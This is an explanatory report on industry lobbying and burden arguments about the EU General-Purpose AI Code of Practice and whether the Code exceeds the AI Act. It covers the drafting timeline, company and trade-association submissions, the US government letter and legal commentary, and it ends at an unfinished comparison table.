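# Industry burden arguments against the EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, 2024–2025

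## What the Code is and how it was written

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the Code) is a voluntary document that describes how developers of general-purpose AI models can comply with the AI Act, the European Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence. The AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises these developers, appointed thirteen independent experts to lead the drafting, which ended in July 2025. During the drafting, trade associations and AI companies argued that successive drafts were too burdensome and went beyond the Act, and much of the dispute concerned this second complaint. European executives asked for a two-year delay, and Meta refused to sign the final text.

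### Two tiers of duty

The AI Act entered into force on 1 August 2024. Much of it regulates particular uses of AI, such as hiring or medical devices, but one chapter covers general-purpose AI models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The Act defines a general-purpose AI model as one that displays "significant generality", can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many different products. The company that develops such a model and places it on the EU market is its provider.

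*Article 53*, in the European Commission's consolidated text, requires every provider to keep technical documentation of its model, covering training, testing and evaluation results, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The provider must also give companies that build the model into their own products enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own obligations. It needs a policy for complying with EU copyright law, including for detecting when rightsholders have reserved their works from text and data mining. It must also publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of the content used for training, on a template from the AI Office. Providers are exempt from the two documentation duties if they release a model under a free and open-source licence and make its weights (the numbers learned in training), architecture and usage information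 public. They must still have a copyright policy and publish the training summary, and the exemption does not apply to models that carry systemic risk.

Systemic risk triggers the second tier. The term covers risks that are specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models and that significantly affect the EU market, either because the models reach many people or because they could harm public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. Such risk is hard to measure directly, so *Article 51*, in the European Commission's text, uses training compute as a proxy. It presumes that a model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations used to measure computing work. The Commission can also designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel, and it can amend the threshold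 as algorithms and hardware improve.

Under Commission guidelines of July 2025, a provider may contest the presumption of systemic risk by trying to show from the model's capabilities that the model poses no such risk despite its training compute. The legal blog Technology's Legal Edge summarised the guidelines in *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025).

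Providers of systemic-risk models owe four further duties under *Article 55*, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu:

- evaluate the model with standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", including adversarial testing, in which testers deliberately try to make the model misbehave
- assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at EU level
- track serious incidents and report them to the AI Office "without undue delay"
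- ensure an "adequate level" of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure

A compliance officer could not run a testing programme from that list. It does not specify which evaluations count as state of the art, how many days make an undue delay, or what security is adequate against which attackers. Independent testing is not on the list either, but appears in Recital 114, in the explanatory preamble. The Act left the detail to codes of practice.

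### What a code is for

Negotiators added codes of practice to the Act during the closed talks that produced its final text. Neither the member states' Council nor the European Parliament had proposed them in its own version. The idea apparently goes back to a November 2023 paper in which the French, German and Italian governments opposed untested rules for these models and preferred mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct. Companies later attacked the Code as burdensome, but it seems to have started out as the lighter option.

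*Article 56*, also at artificialintelligenceact.eu, instructs the AI Office to "encourage and facilitate" codes that contribute to the proper application of the Act. The office must aim for a code that covers "at least" the obligations in Articles 53 and 55. Measures against systemic risk must be proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability. A code should state its objectives and contain commitments or measures to achieve them, "including key performance indicators as appropriate". Those indicators should reflect differences in size and capacity between participants. In the later argument, advocates of detailed commitments could cite "at least" and the reference to indicators, while companies worried about cost could cite proportionality.

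Article 56 also allowed the Commission to adopt common rules for carrying out the obligations in Articles 53 and 55 if no code was ready by 2 August 2025 or if the AI Office judged it inadequate. Companies that hoped the Code would collapse were therefore taking a risk, because those obligations would have remained and the Commission could have replaced a voluntary code with binding rules.

The original Act gave the Commission another way to make a code compulsory, by formally approving it and giving it "general validity" throughout the EU. The Commission lost that power in July 2026, when the AI Omnibus, formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), replaced the paragraph that granted it. The Commission must still assess whether codes cover the obligations, monitor how well they work and publish its assessment of their adequacy.

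### What signing changes

The European Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed that the Code is adequate. A provider that signs it may rely on it to demonstrate compliance with Articles 53 and 55. According to its *General FAQ*, the Commission then focuses its enforcement on whether the provider adheres to the Code. Signing is attractive because the provider knows in advance which measures the regulator will look for.

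Until European harmonised standards exist, signatories can use the Code as evidence that they comply with the AI Act, but the Commission can still find that they have broken the law. Harmonised standards are technical standards that standards bodies write at the Commission's request. Under the Act, only these standards carry a "presumption of conformity", which means that a company that follows them counts as compliant.

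A provider that does not sign must demonstrate compliance by "alternative adequate means". The Commission expects it to report the measures it has taken and explain how they satisfy the Act, for instance through a gap analysis comparing them with those in the Code. It may also face more requests for information and for access to its models for evaluation, because the AI Office starts out knowing less about how the provider works.

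The European Commission maintained in its questions and answers on the final text that the Code "does not impose obligations", and this is legally correct. No provider infringes the Act by declining to sign, and a signatory may withdraw at any time. But the suggested gap analysis gives the Code some authority over companies that have rejected it, since they may still have to explain how their own practices compare with its measures. The Code's length and detail therefore matter to a provider that expects to do that work, whether or not it signs.

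Providers can sign individual chapters and lose the benefits of signing only for the chapters they leave out. xAI, for example, signed only the safety and security chapter, so it must show by other means that it meets its transparency and copyright duties. The AI Office will review the Code at least every two years, and signatories choose whether to sign each updated version.

### The drafting

The timetable was tight. Article 56 required a finished code by 2 May 2025, nine months after the Act entered into force. The European Commission's *Call for Expression of Interest* (2024), which invited organisations and experts to take part, warned that the process would have to be "efficient and streamlined". The AI Office also ran a public consultation before drafting began and received about 430 responses.

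The AI Office selected the chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups from independent experts who had volunteered. The first group dealt with transparency and copyright. The other three covered how to assess systemic risk, how to reduce it by technical means, and how to reduce it through company governance. The chairs drafted the Code, and everyone else commented in meetings or in writing through a plenary. The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* page put the plenary at nearly 1,000 participants in March 2025, including model developers, companies that build on the models, trade bodies, rightsholders, academics and civil society groups. By the end, the Commission counted more than 1,400.

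Model providers had seats in the plenary, and the AI Office also invited them to separate workshops with the chairs at each stage of the drafting, as the European Commission announced in autumn 2024. The first workshop took place on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft, and the timetable listed a fourth for late March 2025. The office had minutes taken for the other participants to read. The chairs did not plan comparable workshops for civil society organisations and downstream companies until the third draft, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025).

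| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 30 July 2024 | The AI Office invites organisations and experts to take part |
| 30 September 2024 | The plenary meets for the first time |
| 14 November 2024 | First draft, with comments due by 28 November |
| 19 December 2024 | Second draft, with comments due by 15 January 2025 |
| 11 March 2025 | Third draft, with comments due by 30 March |
| 2 May 2025 | The legal deadline for a finished code passes |
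| 10 July 2025 | The Commission publishes the final text |
| 2 August 2025 | The duties begin to apply to new models |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission's enforcement powers begin |
| 2 August 2027 | Models already on the market before August 2025 must comply |

The tight schedule affected the drafts. Participants had two weeks to comment on the first draft and sent in 354 written submissions, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The chairs then had three weeks to read these and produce a new version. In their opening statement to the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), they cited the "short timeframe" and described the text as a work in progress. They said they had mainly clarified the first draft and added essential details. The Commission had expected the third draft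 in the week of 17 February, but it came out on 11 March. Across all rounds, the Commission counted more than 1,600 written submissions and 40 workshops.

The Code's structure changed across the first three drafts. The first draft consisted of goals, measures and sub-measures. In the second, the chairs reorganised it into objectives, commitments and measures, and added preliminary key performance indicators (KPIs), which are measurable tests of whether a company has met a commitment. In the third, they dropped the KPIs and cut the structure to two commitments for all providers and sixteen for providers of systemic-risk models.

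The Code was legally due in May but appeared ten weeks late, leaving providers 23 days before the duties it was meant to explain took effect. The companies therefore had a fair complaint about timing, whatever the merits of their other complaints. The Commission partly addressed it by promising that, for the first year, the AI Office would treat signatories that had not yet implemented every commitment as acting in good faith.

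### The three chapters

The final Code has three chapters, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The first two are for all providers of general-purpose AI models and correspond to Article 53. The third corresponds to Article 55 and concerns only the few companies with systemic-risk models, though others may adopt it.

The Transparency chapter contains a single commitment, built around a standard form. Signatories record details such as the model's architecture, permitted uses, training data and energy consumption, and keep the record for ten years. They normally answer requests from downstream companies within 14 days, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The commitment does not apply to free and open-source models unless they carry systemic risk.

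The Copyright chapter also has one commitment. Signatories adopt a copyright policy, do not bypass paywalls when they collect training data from the web, and obey machine-readable opt-outs such as robots.txt, a file that lists which parts of a website automated crawlers should not visit. They also take technical steps against infringing outputs and name a contact for rightsholders' complaints. A court can still find that a company following the chapter has broken copyright law.

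The Safety and Security chapter is by far the longest, with ten commitments, and it drew the most criticism. It centres on two documents. The Framework is a provider's general policy for managing systemic risk across its models. The provider defines measurable tiers of risk, including at least one that none of its models has yet reached, decides which tiers it will accept, and estimates when its models will pass the highest tier reached so far. The Model Report covers one model. Before release, the provider identifies the risks the model might pose, analyses them through evaluations and other evidence, and judges, with a safety margin, whether they are acceptable. If they are not, it adds safeguards or restrictions and repeats the steps. It then reports the results to the AI Office.

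Other commitments cover security, responsibility inside the company and serious incidents. The chapter makes Article 55's requirement to report incidents "without undue delay" more precise by setting deadlines according to severity, down to two days for an incident affecting critical infrastructure.

### Enforcement and fines

The Commission could not enforce the duties during the first year they applied. Since 2 August 2026, as the law firm WSGR explained the next day, it has been able to demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, require corrective measures and, in serious cases, request that a provider withdraw a model from the market. The AI Omnibus postponed the rules on high-risk systems, the AI applications that the Act regulates according to their use, but did not change this date.

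Article 101 of the AI Act caps fines at 3% of a provider's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The 3% limit applies once turnover passes €500 million, so a company with a turnover of €100 billion could be fined up to €3 billion. The Commission can fine a provider that has intentionally or negligently infringed the Act, given misleading information, refused access to a model or failed to carry out a measure the Commission requested. It must first present its preliminary findings and hear the provider. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. When setting a fine, the Commission must also consider any commitments the provider has made under a code of practice.

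## What trade associations and companies told the drafters

Throughout the drafting, the AI Office heard from the providers that could face those fines and from trade associations representing them, smaller developers, and companies that build on the providers' models. Most said they wanted a code, but they objected to how demanding this one was. Their complaints about outside testing of models and about copyright persisted from the second draft to the final text.

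### The first and second drafts

The European Commission collected comments on the first draft through an online survey. Respondents rated each measure on a scale from one they would remove entirely to one that was "close to where it needs to be". ACT | The App Association, which campaigns for small software firms, replied on 28 November 2024. It warned that extensive documentation could burden small companies most, and asked for ready-made templates and lighter duties according to size and risk. Respondents could also suggest KPIs. For the documentation measure, ACT proposed the percentage of fields pre-filled with templates or guides from regulators, which would have measured the regulator's performance more than the company's.

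CCIA Europe, the Brussels arm of a US trade association for technology companies, was much harsher about the second draft and praised nothing in it. In *EU's GPAI Code* (2024), published on the same day as the draft, it complained that the experts had revived ideas that EU legislators had rejected, such as mandatory third-party assessment and different treatment for smaller and larger developers. Its senior policy manager, Boniface de Champris, said that the text was worse than the first draft "in critical areas", endangered trade secrets and threatened the security of the models. He warned that developers might not sign without major improvements.

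CCIA Europe also criticised the pace of drafting. It said that stakeholders had only ten days to review the first draft, and that the drafters then handled hundreds of responses within two weeks. Stakeholders had ten working days, but the drafters had three weeks to handle the responses.

The two associations both complained of burden, but they disagreed on whether small firms should get lighter treatment. ACT asked for it, while CCIA Europe listed it among the ideas that legislators had rejected.

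Only fragments of Meta's objections to the second draft are known. *Coded for Privileged Access*, an April 2025 report by the German group LobbyControl and Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence on EU policy, quotes a confidential Meta paper from early 2025. Meta called the draft "regulatory overreach" that "poses a significant threat to AI innovation in the EU". The published extracts do not show which measures Meta objected to.

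### Papers in the German lobby register

Google's and Microsoft's objections are easier to examine because both companies lobbied the German government, and Germany's public lobbying register includes the papers that companies send. Companies had reason to lobby national ministries because the member states, through the AI Board, would help judge whether the Code was adequate.

The papers carry no author names, but the Lobbyregister shows who filed them. Microsoft Deutschland GmbH filed the papers on the second and third drafts under an entry on the AI Act, *EU Verordnung zur Festlegung harmonisierter Vorschriften für künstliche Intelligenz (KI Verordnung)* (2024). Google Germany GmbH filed six papers under an entry on safety standards and the Code, *Erarbeitung von Sicherheitsstandards für KI-Modelle und Sicherstellung von internationaler Harmonisierung* (2024).

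| Sent | Company | Paper | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 October 2024 | Google | 11 pages | Economy Ministry |
| 15 January 2025 | Google | 102 pages | Economy Ministry |
| 10 February 2025 | Microsoft | 2 pages on the second draft | Economy Ministry |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | 1 page in German | Members of the Bundestag |
| 17 February 2025 | Google | 2 pages in English, and a separate paper of 7 pages | Finance Ministry |
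| 25 February 2025 | Google | 7 pages | Digital and Transport Ministry |
| 8 April 2025 | Microsoft | 5 pages on the third draft | Economy Ministry |

Google sent its first paper on the day of the first workshop for providers, before a draft existed. It sent its 102-page paper to the Economy Ministry on the day comments on the second draft closed.

Google wrote the short papers of 17 February for readers outside the field. In the English paper, *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, it warned of "overly prescriptive, unnecessary and possibly dangerous rules" and argued that the burden would also fall on carmakers, banks and drug companies that adapt models for their own use. It wanted the Code to require only "reasonable efforts" on copyright and to let providers report sizes in bands instead of exact counts. It also told the Finance Ministry that "members of civil society" led the working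 groups. In the German version for members of parliament, *AI Act Code of Practice*, Google described the same people, more accurately, as scientists and academic experts.

In *Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act's second draft*, Microsoft acknowledged "some welcome improvements and clarifications" but asked for substantial revisions. It wanted the Code to define outcomes and let providers choose the methods. It also wanted the Code to cover only what a provider can do to the model, not the products that other companies build with it.

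### The third draft

The chairs had dropped the KPIs by the third draft, of March 2025, and most associations acknowledged some progress. Elias Papadopoulos, policy director of DOT Europe, which represents internet companies, told Euronews that the text was "somewhat improved" (Kroet, *Industry flags 'serious concerns' with latest draft of EU AI code*). He still objected that the draft required third-party risk assessment both before and after release. De Champris of CCIA Europe conceded "limited progress" from a "highly problematic predecessor".

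In *How to Finalise the GPAI Code*, a post on its Disruptive Competition Project blog that spring, CCIA Europe declined to compare drafts, arguing that the AI Act was the only relevant benchmark. It objected to external assessments, rules for models still in development, and detailed instructions for setting up evaluation teams, but called the draft's new category of "safely derived" models positive in principle. It also argued that a code exceeding the Act would leave signatories worse off than companies that did not sign. This holds only if the other route to compliance imposes little burden. Thomas Regnier, a Commission spokesperson, said that signing would mean less administrative work (Haeck, 2025, *EU sails past deadline to tame AI models amid vocal US opposition*).

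The German internet association eco, which has about 1,000 member companies, gave the most balanced account of the draft. In its *Positionpaper on the third draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), eco praised the new model card, a standard documentation form that told companies what information to provide and to whom, and kept answers short with word limits. It also welcomed the narrower treatment of risks, which now focused on high-impact capabilities. But eco thought ten years was too long to keep records after a model's shutdown, and five working days too short to submit an assessment of the provider's Framework. It also warned that small firms would struggle to meet staff qualification requirements, such as a PhD for evaluators.

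Microsoft's second paper, *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, was similarly balanced. Microsoft welcomed the closer match between the transparency section and the Act, and proposed an amendment for almost every objection. Several amendments were modest, such as accepting evaluations in more than one language if they covered only the languages that a provider claims to support.

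National digital associations published an open letter, *A Code of Practice that works for Europe*, in April 2025. Agence Europe counted twelve associations in *Several European digital lobbies warn of administrative burden*, but the copy on the Czech Confederation of Industry's website has fifteen signatories, including Germany's Bitkom, France's Numeum and the Netherlands' NLdigital. The signatories called the draft "an encouraging - but still insufficient - step in the right direction". They objected to heavy reporting and to legal uncertainty for companies that fine-tune existing models, but did not identify any measure they wanted to change.

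Eight associations from Central and Eastern Europe set out eleven detailed objections in a separate letter of 1 April. They too found the draft better than its predecessor. Some of their objections, however, were beyond the drafters' power to fix. "Like the AI Act", the associations wrote, the Code was "not rooted in scientific practice and evidence". That objection applied to the Act itself, which the drafters could not rewrite.

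The draft let small firms that lacked the money or expertise depart from its demanding standards for model evaluation, provided they notified the AI Office and agreed an alternative with it. ACT | The App Association pointed out that a small company might not have the legal staff to negotiate such an exception, and that the draft gave no examples of an acceptable one. It asked for templates, checklists and fixed timelines. The complaint is fair, but few small firms train models large enough to fall under the rules for systemic risk.

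Copyright drew as much industry opposition as safety did. Corporate Europe Observatory reported that BusinessEurope, the European employers' federation, called it the "make or break" chapter in a document sent to a Swedish ministry. Google and Microsoft objected that the second draft reversed the burden of proof by making developers show that they complied. The third draft required only "reasonable efforts" to learn how outside suppliers had collected their datasets. The eight associations still wanted to delete two measures, one against models reproducing their training material and one to stop search engines from demoting websites that opt out of AI training. They also wanted any opt-out protocol other than robots.txt to count only if model developers had agreed to it, which would have let developers veto other ways for rightsholders to opt out.

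Rightsholders thought the copyright chapter was too weak. Iacob Gammeltoft of News Media Europe, which represents 2,700 news brands, told Euronews that the draft raised the question of whether having no code would be better. The chairs faced opposition from both sides, and satisfying one would have made the other's complaint worse.

Ten associations made a last joint appeal in May, *Putting Simplification into Action* (2025). The signatories included CCIA Europe, DOT Europe, the Business Software Alliance and two associations that had already signed the April letter, so the statements should not be counted as fully separate. They said the Code could be "a valuable tool" but asked for a much simpler final draft. They objected to mandatory third parties in risk assessment, complex notification and reporting, some of the copyright measures, and unclear effects on companies that build on the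 models.

### The letter from the US government

In April 2025 the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission and several European governments. A person familiar with the letter told Bloomberg that the Mission called the Code excessively burdensome and asked the EU to pause the whole AI Act until it had addressed American concerns (*US pressures Europe to ditch AI rulebook*, The Star, 2025).

The US government wanted the text to be more flexible, less prescriptive, more closely aligned with the Act and more protective of trade secrets, according to *How the US government wants to rewrite EU's code of practice* (Bertuzzi, 2025), which drew on a copy of the comments. Haeck, who also obtained the letter, noted that it closely followed concerns US technology companies and their lobbyists had already raised. The letter therefore added more political pressure than new arguments.

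The Commission confirmed it had received the letter and continued with the Code. In May, an AI Office official told Euronews that US companies remained "very proactive" and that their attitude had not changed under the new US administration (Kroet, 2025, *US companies still engaging with AI Code despite Trump, says EU official*).

### Reactions to the final text

Three associations that had criticised the third draft responded differently to the final Code on the day the Commission published it. CCIA Europe, in *AI Act* (2025), said the Code "still imposes a disproportionate burden on AI providers". It acknowledged that the experts had streamlined the safety measures, but found them "overly prescriptive", particularly on external evaluations. It also thought the copyright section had become worse, with new requirements for handling complaints and for search engines.

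The German association Bitkom (2025) saw the Code as a chance for legal certainty. It thought the Code was simpler and closer to the Act than the early drafts, and praised the safety measures for focusing on results rather than prescribing particular methods. It also welcomed what it understood as a general release from responsibility for data obtained from third parties. Its main objection was to a stricter duty to search for risks without a fixed list. It said this duty, combined with vaguely defined risks to fundamental rights and society, would create new uncertainty. It also expected more bureaucracy in documenting rightsholders' complaints.

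The Business Software Alliance gave the most favorable response. In *BSA Reaction to EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2025), it credited the experts with protecting trade secrets better, adding flexibility and aligning the code more closely with the Act, but it still had concerns about some provisions. Like CCIA Europe, it wanted companies to have more time.

CCIA Europe and Bitkom came to opposite conclusions about whether the safety measures in the same text were still too prescriptive. This may be partly because companies wanted two things that are hard to combine. In the spring, CCIA Europe had asked for "far greater precision" and objected to "highly prescriptive measures" in the same blog post. A code can meet both demands by stating precisely what a company must achieve and leaving the method open, but that also leaves the company less sure that it has done enough. Bitkom's complaint about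 the open-ended search for risks is an example.

### Four arguments about burden

The submissions contain four separate arguments that the Code would be a burden, and some are much better supported than others.

The most concrete burden argument was that paperwork would take specialists away from safety work. Microsoft objected to reports every six months on whether providers were following their Frameworks and whether the Frameworks were adequate. It said these reports would "divert AI safety engineering and research resources towards producing redundant documentation", and proposed updates when a model's risk profile had changed substantially. On the third draft, it complained that providers would have to submit forecasts and plans for reducing risk four weeks after first notifying the AI Office about a model, in most cases before they had finished training it. It also listed nine of the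 sixteen commitments for systemic-risk models as overlapping.

Anyone with the draft could check that last point, which makes it stronger than a general complaint about bureaucracy. Google argued more loosely that the six-monthly reports would keep "essential personnel away from core business", a term that covers much more than safety.

The second argument is that rules would lock in immature methods. Microsoft feared that a set percentage of engineering hours for risk assessment would entrench current practice when providers should be developing new techniques and automated tools. It objected to the PhD criterion on similar grounds, saying nobody had established which qualifications make a good evaluator. It also called the science of evaluating models "nascent" and said few outside experts could assess these risks.

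The argument that evaluation science is immature is persuasive against rules about inputs, such as hours or degrees. It is less persuasive for leaving assessment to the provider, because a company evaluating its own model has to rely on the same science.

Trade secrets were the third concern. Microsoft did not want to describe how a model's architecture differed from standard practice, or "each step or stage" of training. Google objected to disclosing parameter counts, training infrastructure, energy use and data licence details. The eight associations added that competitors could learn from a published list of the main websites a company had crawled.

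The strength of this argument depends on who receives the information. Publishing a list of websites reveals it to every competitor, while technical documentation goes to the AI Office or national authorities on request. The argument is strongest against the public summary of training data, which, as the eight associations acknowledged, was not formally part of the Code. It also has some force against sharing information with companies that build on a model, because they may also be customers of a rival. Google and Microsoft both suggested reporting ranges instead of exact figures, which was a sensible compromise.

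The last argument, that the Code would harm Europe's competitiveness, was the most common and the least specific. Google cited low productivity growth and declining investment. The April letter's signatories cited the Draghi report, a 2024 study of Europe's economic weakness. The associations often quoted the Commission's own promises to simplify regulation. BDI, the federation of German industry, said in *Risks to Europe's Competitiveness within the General Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) that the draft threatened innovation and investment.

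Few of them explained how rules for model providers, many of them American, would hold back European industry as a whole. eco came closest, pointing out that the Act did not settle how much fine-tuning makes a company a provider with its own duties, so the rules might reach far more businesses than legislators had expected. This was a real gap, but one to be addressed in the Commission's separate guidelines.

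In *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) countered the lobbying by citing Arthur Mensch, chief executive of the French developer Mistral AI, who had said that Europe's main problem was a fragmented market and slow adoption of AI, not regulation. They also argued that companies often call new rules unworkable and then comply. Google, for example, had said it could not handle requests under the EU's right to be forgotten, and now removes hundreds of thousands of items a year.

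### No cost figures

The submissions contain little about the size of the burden. Microsoft's two papers on the drafts and Google's two short papers of 17 February do not include an estimate of the money or staff time the Code would require. Neither do eco's position paper, the April open letter, the eight associations' letter, the joint statement of May, or CCIA Europe's statements on the second and final drafts. BDI wrote of "highly demanding and costly reporting and compliance burdens" but did not quantify them.

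The drafters did not press for a cost estimate either. In its survey on the first draft, the Commission asked providers which transparency topic would be "the costliest to comply with", from a list that included energy consumption and training data. An answer would have ranked the duties without showing how much each would cost, and the Commission promised to keep responses confidential.

Companies had understandable reasons for not providing cost figures. The text changed every few months, and publishing a compliance budget would have shown competitors how many people a company employed on safety. But Microsoft could have estimated the working days needed for a six-monthly report without revealing much. Without such figures, the Commission could judge whether a measure was redundant or badly designed, but had little basis for judging whether the Code as a whole was disproportionate.

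### Access to the drafters

Industry and its critics each believed that the drafting process favored the other. In a private meeting in January 2025, Google complained to the Commission that other stakeholders "heavily outweighed" model developers, according to Corporate Europe Observatory. CCIA Europe later told Haeck that providers made up only 5 percent of the participants, although they were the Code's "primary subjects".

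Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl argued the opposite in their April report, concluding that large technology companies had "enjoyed structural advantages". They relied on interviews with insiders, some anonymous, and on lobby papers, including confidential ones that Microsoft and Google had submitted to member states.

The two groups' main evidence was the separate workshops for providers. Fifteen US companies, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, Amazon and OpenAI, received invitations and made up nearly half the list. About 350 other organisations could not attend. Sources told the groups that the other participants never received the promised minutes.

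In the larger meetings, participants submitted questions beforehand through an online platform and voted for the ones they liked, and the AI Office normally considered the top ten. Participants could react with emojis but could not unmute themselves or use a chat. Dinah van der Geest of Article 19, a human rights organisation, said that when civil society finally got its own workshop, organisers told participants to expect only minor changes. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain thought the arrangement could be seen as a compromise, since the Act did not require civil society to be included.

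The report is convincing on unequal access, which the Commission's own timetable of provider workshops supports. It is less conclusive about whether industry influenced the Code. Google and Microsoft used identical wording to ask the experts to move large-scale illegal discrimination from the mandatory risks to the optional ones, and the third draft did so. The shared wording suggests that the companies coordinated, or at least borrowed from a common text. But the experts may have had their own reasons for the change, and the report quotes none of the chairs. The report was also written by campaigners against corporate lobbying, and its sources came largely from groups that wanted a stricter Code. Industry did not get everything it asked for, since CCIA Europe was still objecting in July to external evaluations and to a copyright section that it thought had become worse.

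The Commission did not reply to the two groups before they published. Regnier then told Euronews that nobody had received "structural favouring" and that all participants could engage "through the same channels" (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). All participants did have the same access to the plenary and to written comments, but not to the workshops for providers.

On 30 June 2025, Nemitz, a former Commission director, and Oueslati, of the think tank The Future Society, made a more serious allegation about the last weeks of drafting. They wrote that the Commission had given a few leading US companies bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest text. If so, those companies could comment on a version that the other participants had not seen. Nemitz and Oueslati did not name the companies or say when the meetings took place.

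The two campaign groups also questioned the consultants the AI Office had hired to support the drafting: Wavestone, Intellera and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS), a Brussels think tank. Wavestone had a contract to help French companies adopt Microsoft's Copilot assistant, and won a Microsoft partner award in 2024. Intellera belonged to Accenture, which sells generative AI services and works closely with several model developers. CEPS's paying corporate members included Apple, Amazon's cloud division, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

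According to insiders, the consultants organised meetings and communications, and reviewed or summarised the written comments that went into the drafting. The summaries matter most because they can shape what a busy chair notices, but Corporate Europe Observatory offered no example of a distorted one. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management whom the groups consulted, said that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest. He called them "not illegal" but possibly problematic politically or democratically. Wavestone declined to describe its tasks, citing its clients' privacy, and Intellera and CEPS did not respond.

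In June 2025 the groups complained to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They argued that the Commission should have rejected Wavestone and Intellera because both companies had a commercial interest in rules on these models (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*). They cited the tender, which excluded companies with conflicting interests that could harm their work, and a 2020 case in which the Ombudsman had warned about awarding policy contracts to such companies. They also said that the Commission had not responded to their concerns (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*).

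The Ombudsman appears not to have published a decision on the complaint. She had three open inquiries into AI in spring 2026, none of them about the consultants, according to The Brussels Times' *Complaints to EU Ombudsman surge as AI chatbots reshape watchdog's role*. One was about possible gaps between the Code and the AI Act, including on reporting energy consumption.

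## The claim that the Code went beyond the AI Act

Many of the industry's objections to particular measures rested on the legal claim that the Code required things the AI Act does not. Andrews reports in *European Commission receives final version of General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* that CCIA Europe still made this claim about the final text, although a group of members of the European Parliament thought the final Code narrowed the Act.

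### The argument at its strongest

The legal scholar Martin Ebers made the most careful version of the argument in *When Guidance Becomes Overreach*, published on Verfassungsblog in April 2025. He argued that a code of practice exists to clarify obligations that legislators have already set, and that if it adds new ones, appointed experts have in effect changed a law that Parliament and Council negotiated. He said this was the issue with the third draft, whether or not its requirements were reasonable.

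Ebers thought companies would have little choice about following the Code. They could comply with the Act by other means, but he expected the Commission to interpret and enforce it through the Code. He compared the Code to harmonised standards, which companies usually follow because proving compliance another way costs more. The EU's Court of Justice treats those standards as "part of EU law", and he expected it to treat the Code the same way. He also assumed that the Commission would approve the Code through an implementing act, which carries out a law but may not amend or supplement it. The Commission therefore could not lawfully approve a code that contained new duties.

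Companies that refused to sign did face some disadvantages. They would likely face a gap analysis and extra information requests, and they missed the first year's leniency, which Chambers' *Introduction* noted was only for signatories. Digital Watch's *GPAI Code of Practice creates legal uncertainty for non-signatories* reported that Barry Scannell and Leo Moore of the law firm William Fry questioned how voluntary the Code was. Even Gil Gasiola (2025), who supported the Code, thought in *The GPAI Code of Practice* that it could become a regulatory benchmark without every company adopting it.

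Part of Ebers's legal reasoning has not held up. He wrote that following an approved code would create a presumption of conformity, but signatories do not get one (Technology's Legal Edge, *European Union publishes its General Purpose AI Code of Practice*, 2025). He also wrote that the Code would take effect only through an implementing act. Instead, the Commission published an opinion that the Code was adequate, and providers began relying on it. The AI Omnibus has since removed the power to approve a code by implementing act. Ebers's practical point, that the Code would shape enforcement, still holds.

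"Voluntary only in name" overstates how binding the Code is. The Act does not list breaking a Code commitment as a ground for a fine, so breaching a measure that has no basis in the Act cannot by itself lead to one. Signing may still have some legal effect of its own. *The AI Act's GPAI Code*, a commentary from early 2025, noted that EU consumer law on unfair commercial practices can be used against companies that break codes they have adopted.

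### Three meanings of "beyond the Act"

Critics used the phrase "beyond the Act" for three different complaints. One was that a measure had no basis in the Act's text. If that is true, the measure does not belong in a document meant only to show compliance.

The claim can also mean that the Code picks a method for meeting a duty where the Act leaves the method open. Any useful code has to do this to some extent. The objection is then about whether the method is sensible and whether companies can still use a different one, rather than whether the drafters exceeded their powers.

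Companies also complained that the Code revived measures that legislators had considered and rejected. Rejecting a measure suggests that legislators did not want to impose it on everyone, but not that they would have objected to it as a voluntary commitment. CCIA Europe did not cite the negotiating record for either of its examples. Mandatory third-party assessment became a separate dispute. The complaint about treating smaller and larger developers differently is weak, because under Recital 109 of the Act, compliance should take account of a provider's size and allow simpler routes for small companies.

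### How much detail the Act allows

Determining whether each measure in the Code reflects a duty already in the AI Act requires comparing the two texts. The European Commission's answer that the Code imposes no obligations does not settle that question.

The Act itself provides a better reply because, under Article 56, codes should supply the detail missing from Article 55. They should identify the types and sources of systemic risk and set out measures for assessing, managing and documenting them. Article 56 also mentions keeping technical documentation up to date and the level of detail in the public summary of training data.

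Article 56 gave the drafters a specific instruction to go into detail on systemic risk, but for copyright policies only the general instruction to cover Article 53. Detailed copyright measures therefore needed firmer support in Article 53 itself.

*The AI Act's GPAI Code* called the debate a false dichotomy, because codes can also collect good practice and let companies commit to more than the law requires. It suggested a "firewall" between these voluntary commitments and the legal minimum, so that companies would not face enforcement over the voluntary ones. But it conceded that this would not resolve disagreements about what the Act requires.

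The final Code separates the two in places by "encouraging" signatories to take certain measures instead of committing them to do so. For instance, the second draft committed signatories to publishing a summary of their copyright policy, but the final text only encourages it.

The table compares the Act with the drafts and the final Code on the main points in dispute. Inference means running a model after training.

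| Subject | AI Act | Drafts | Final Code |
|---|---|---|---|
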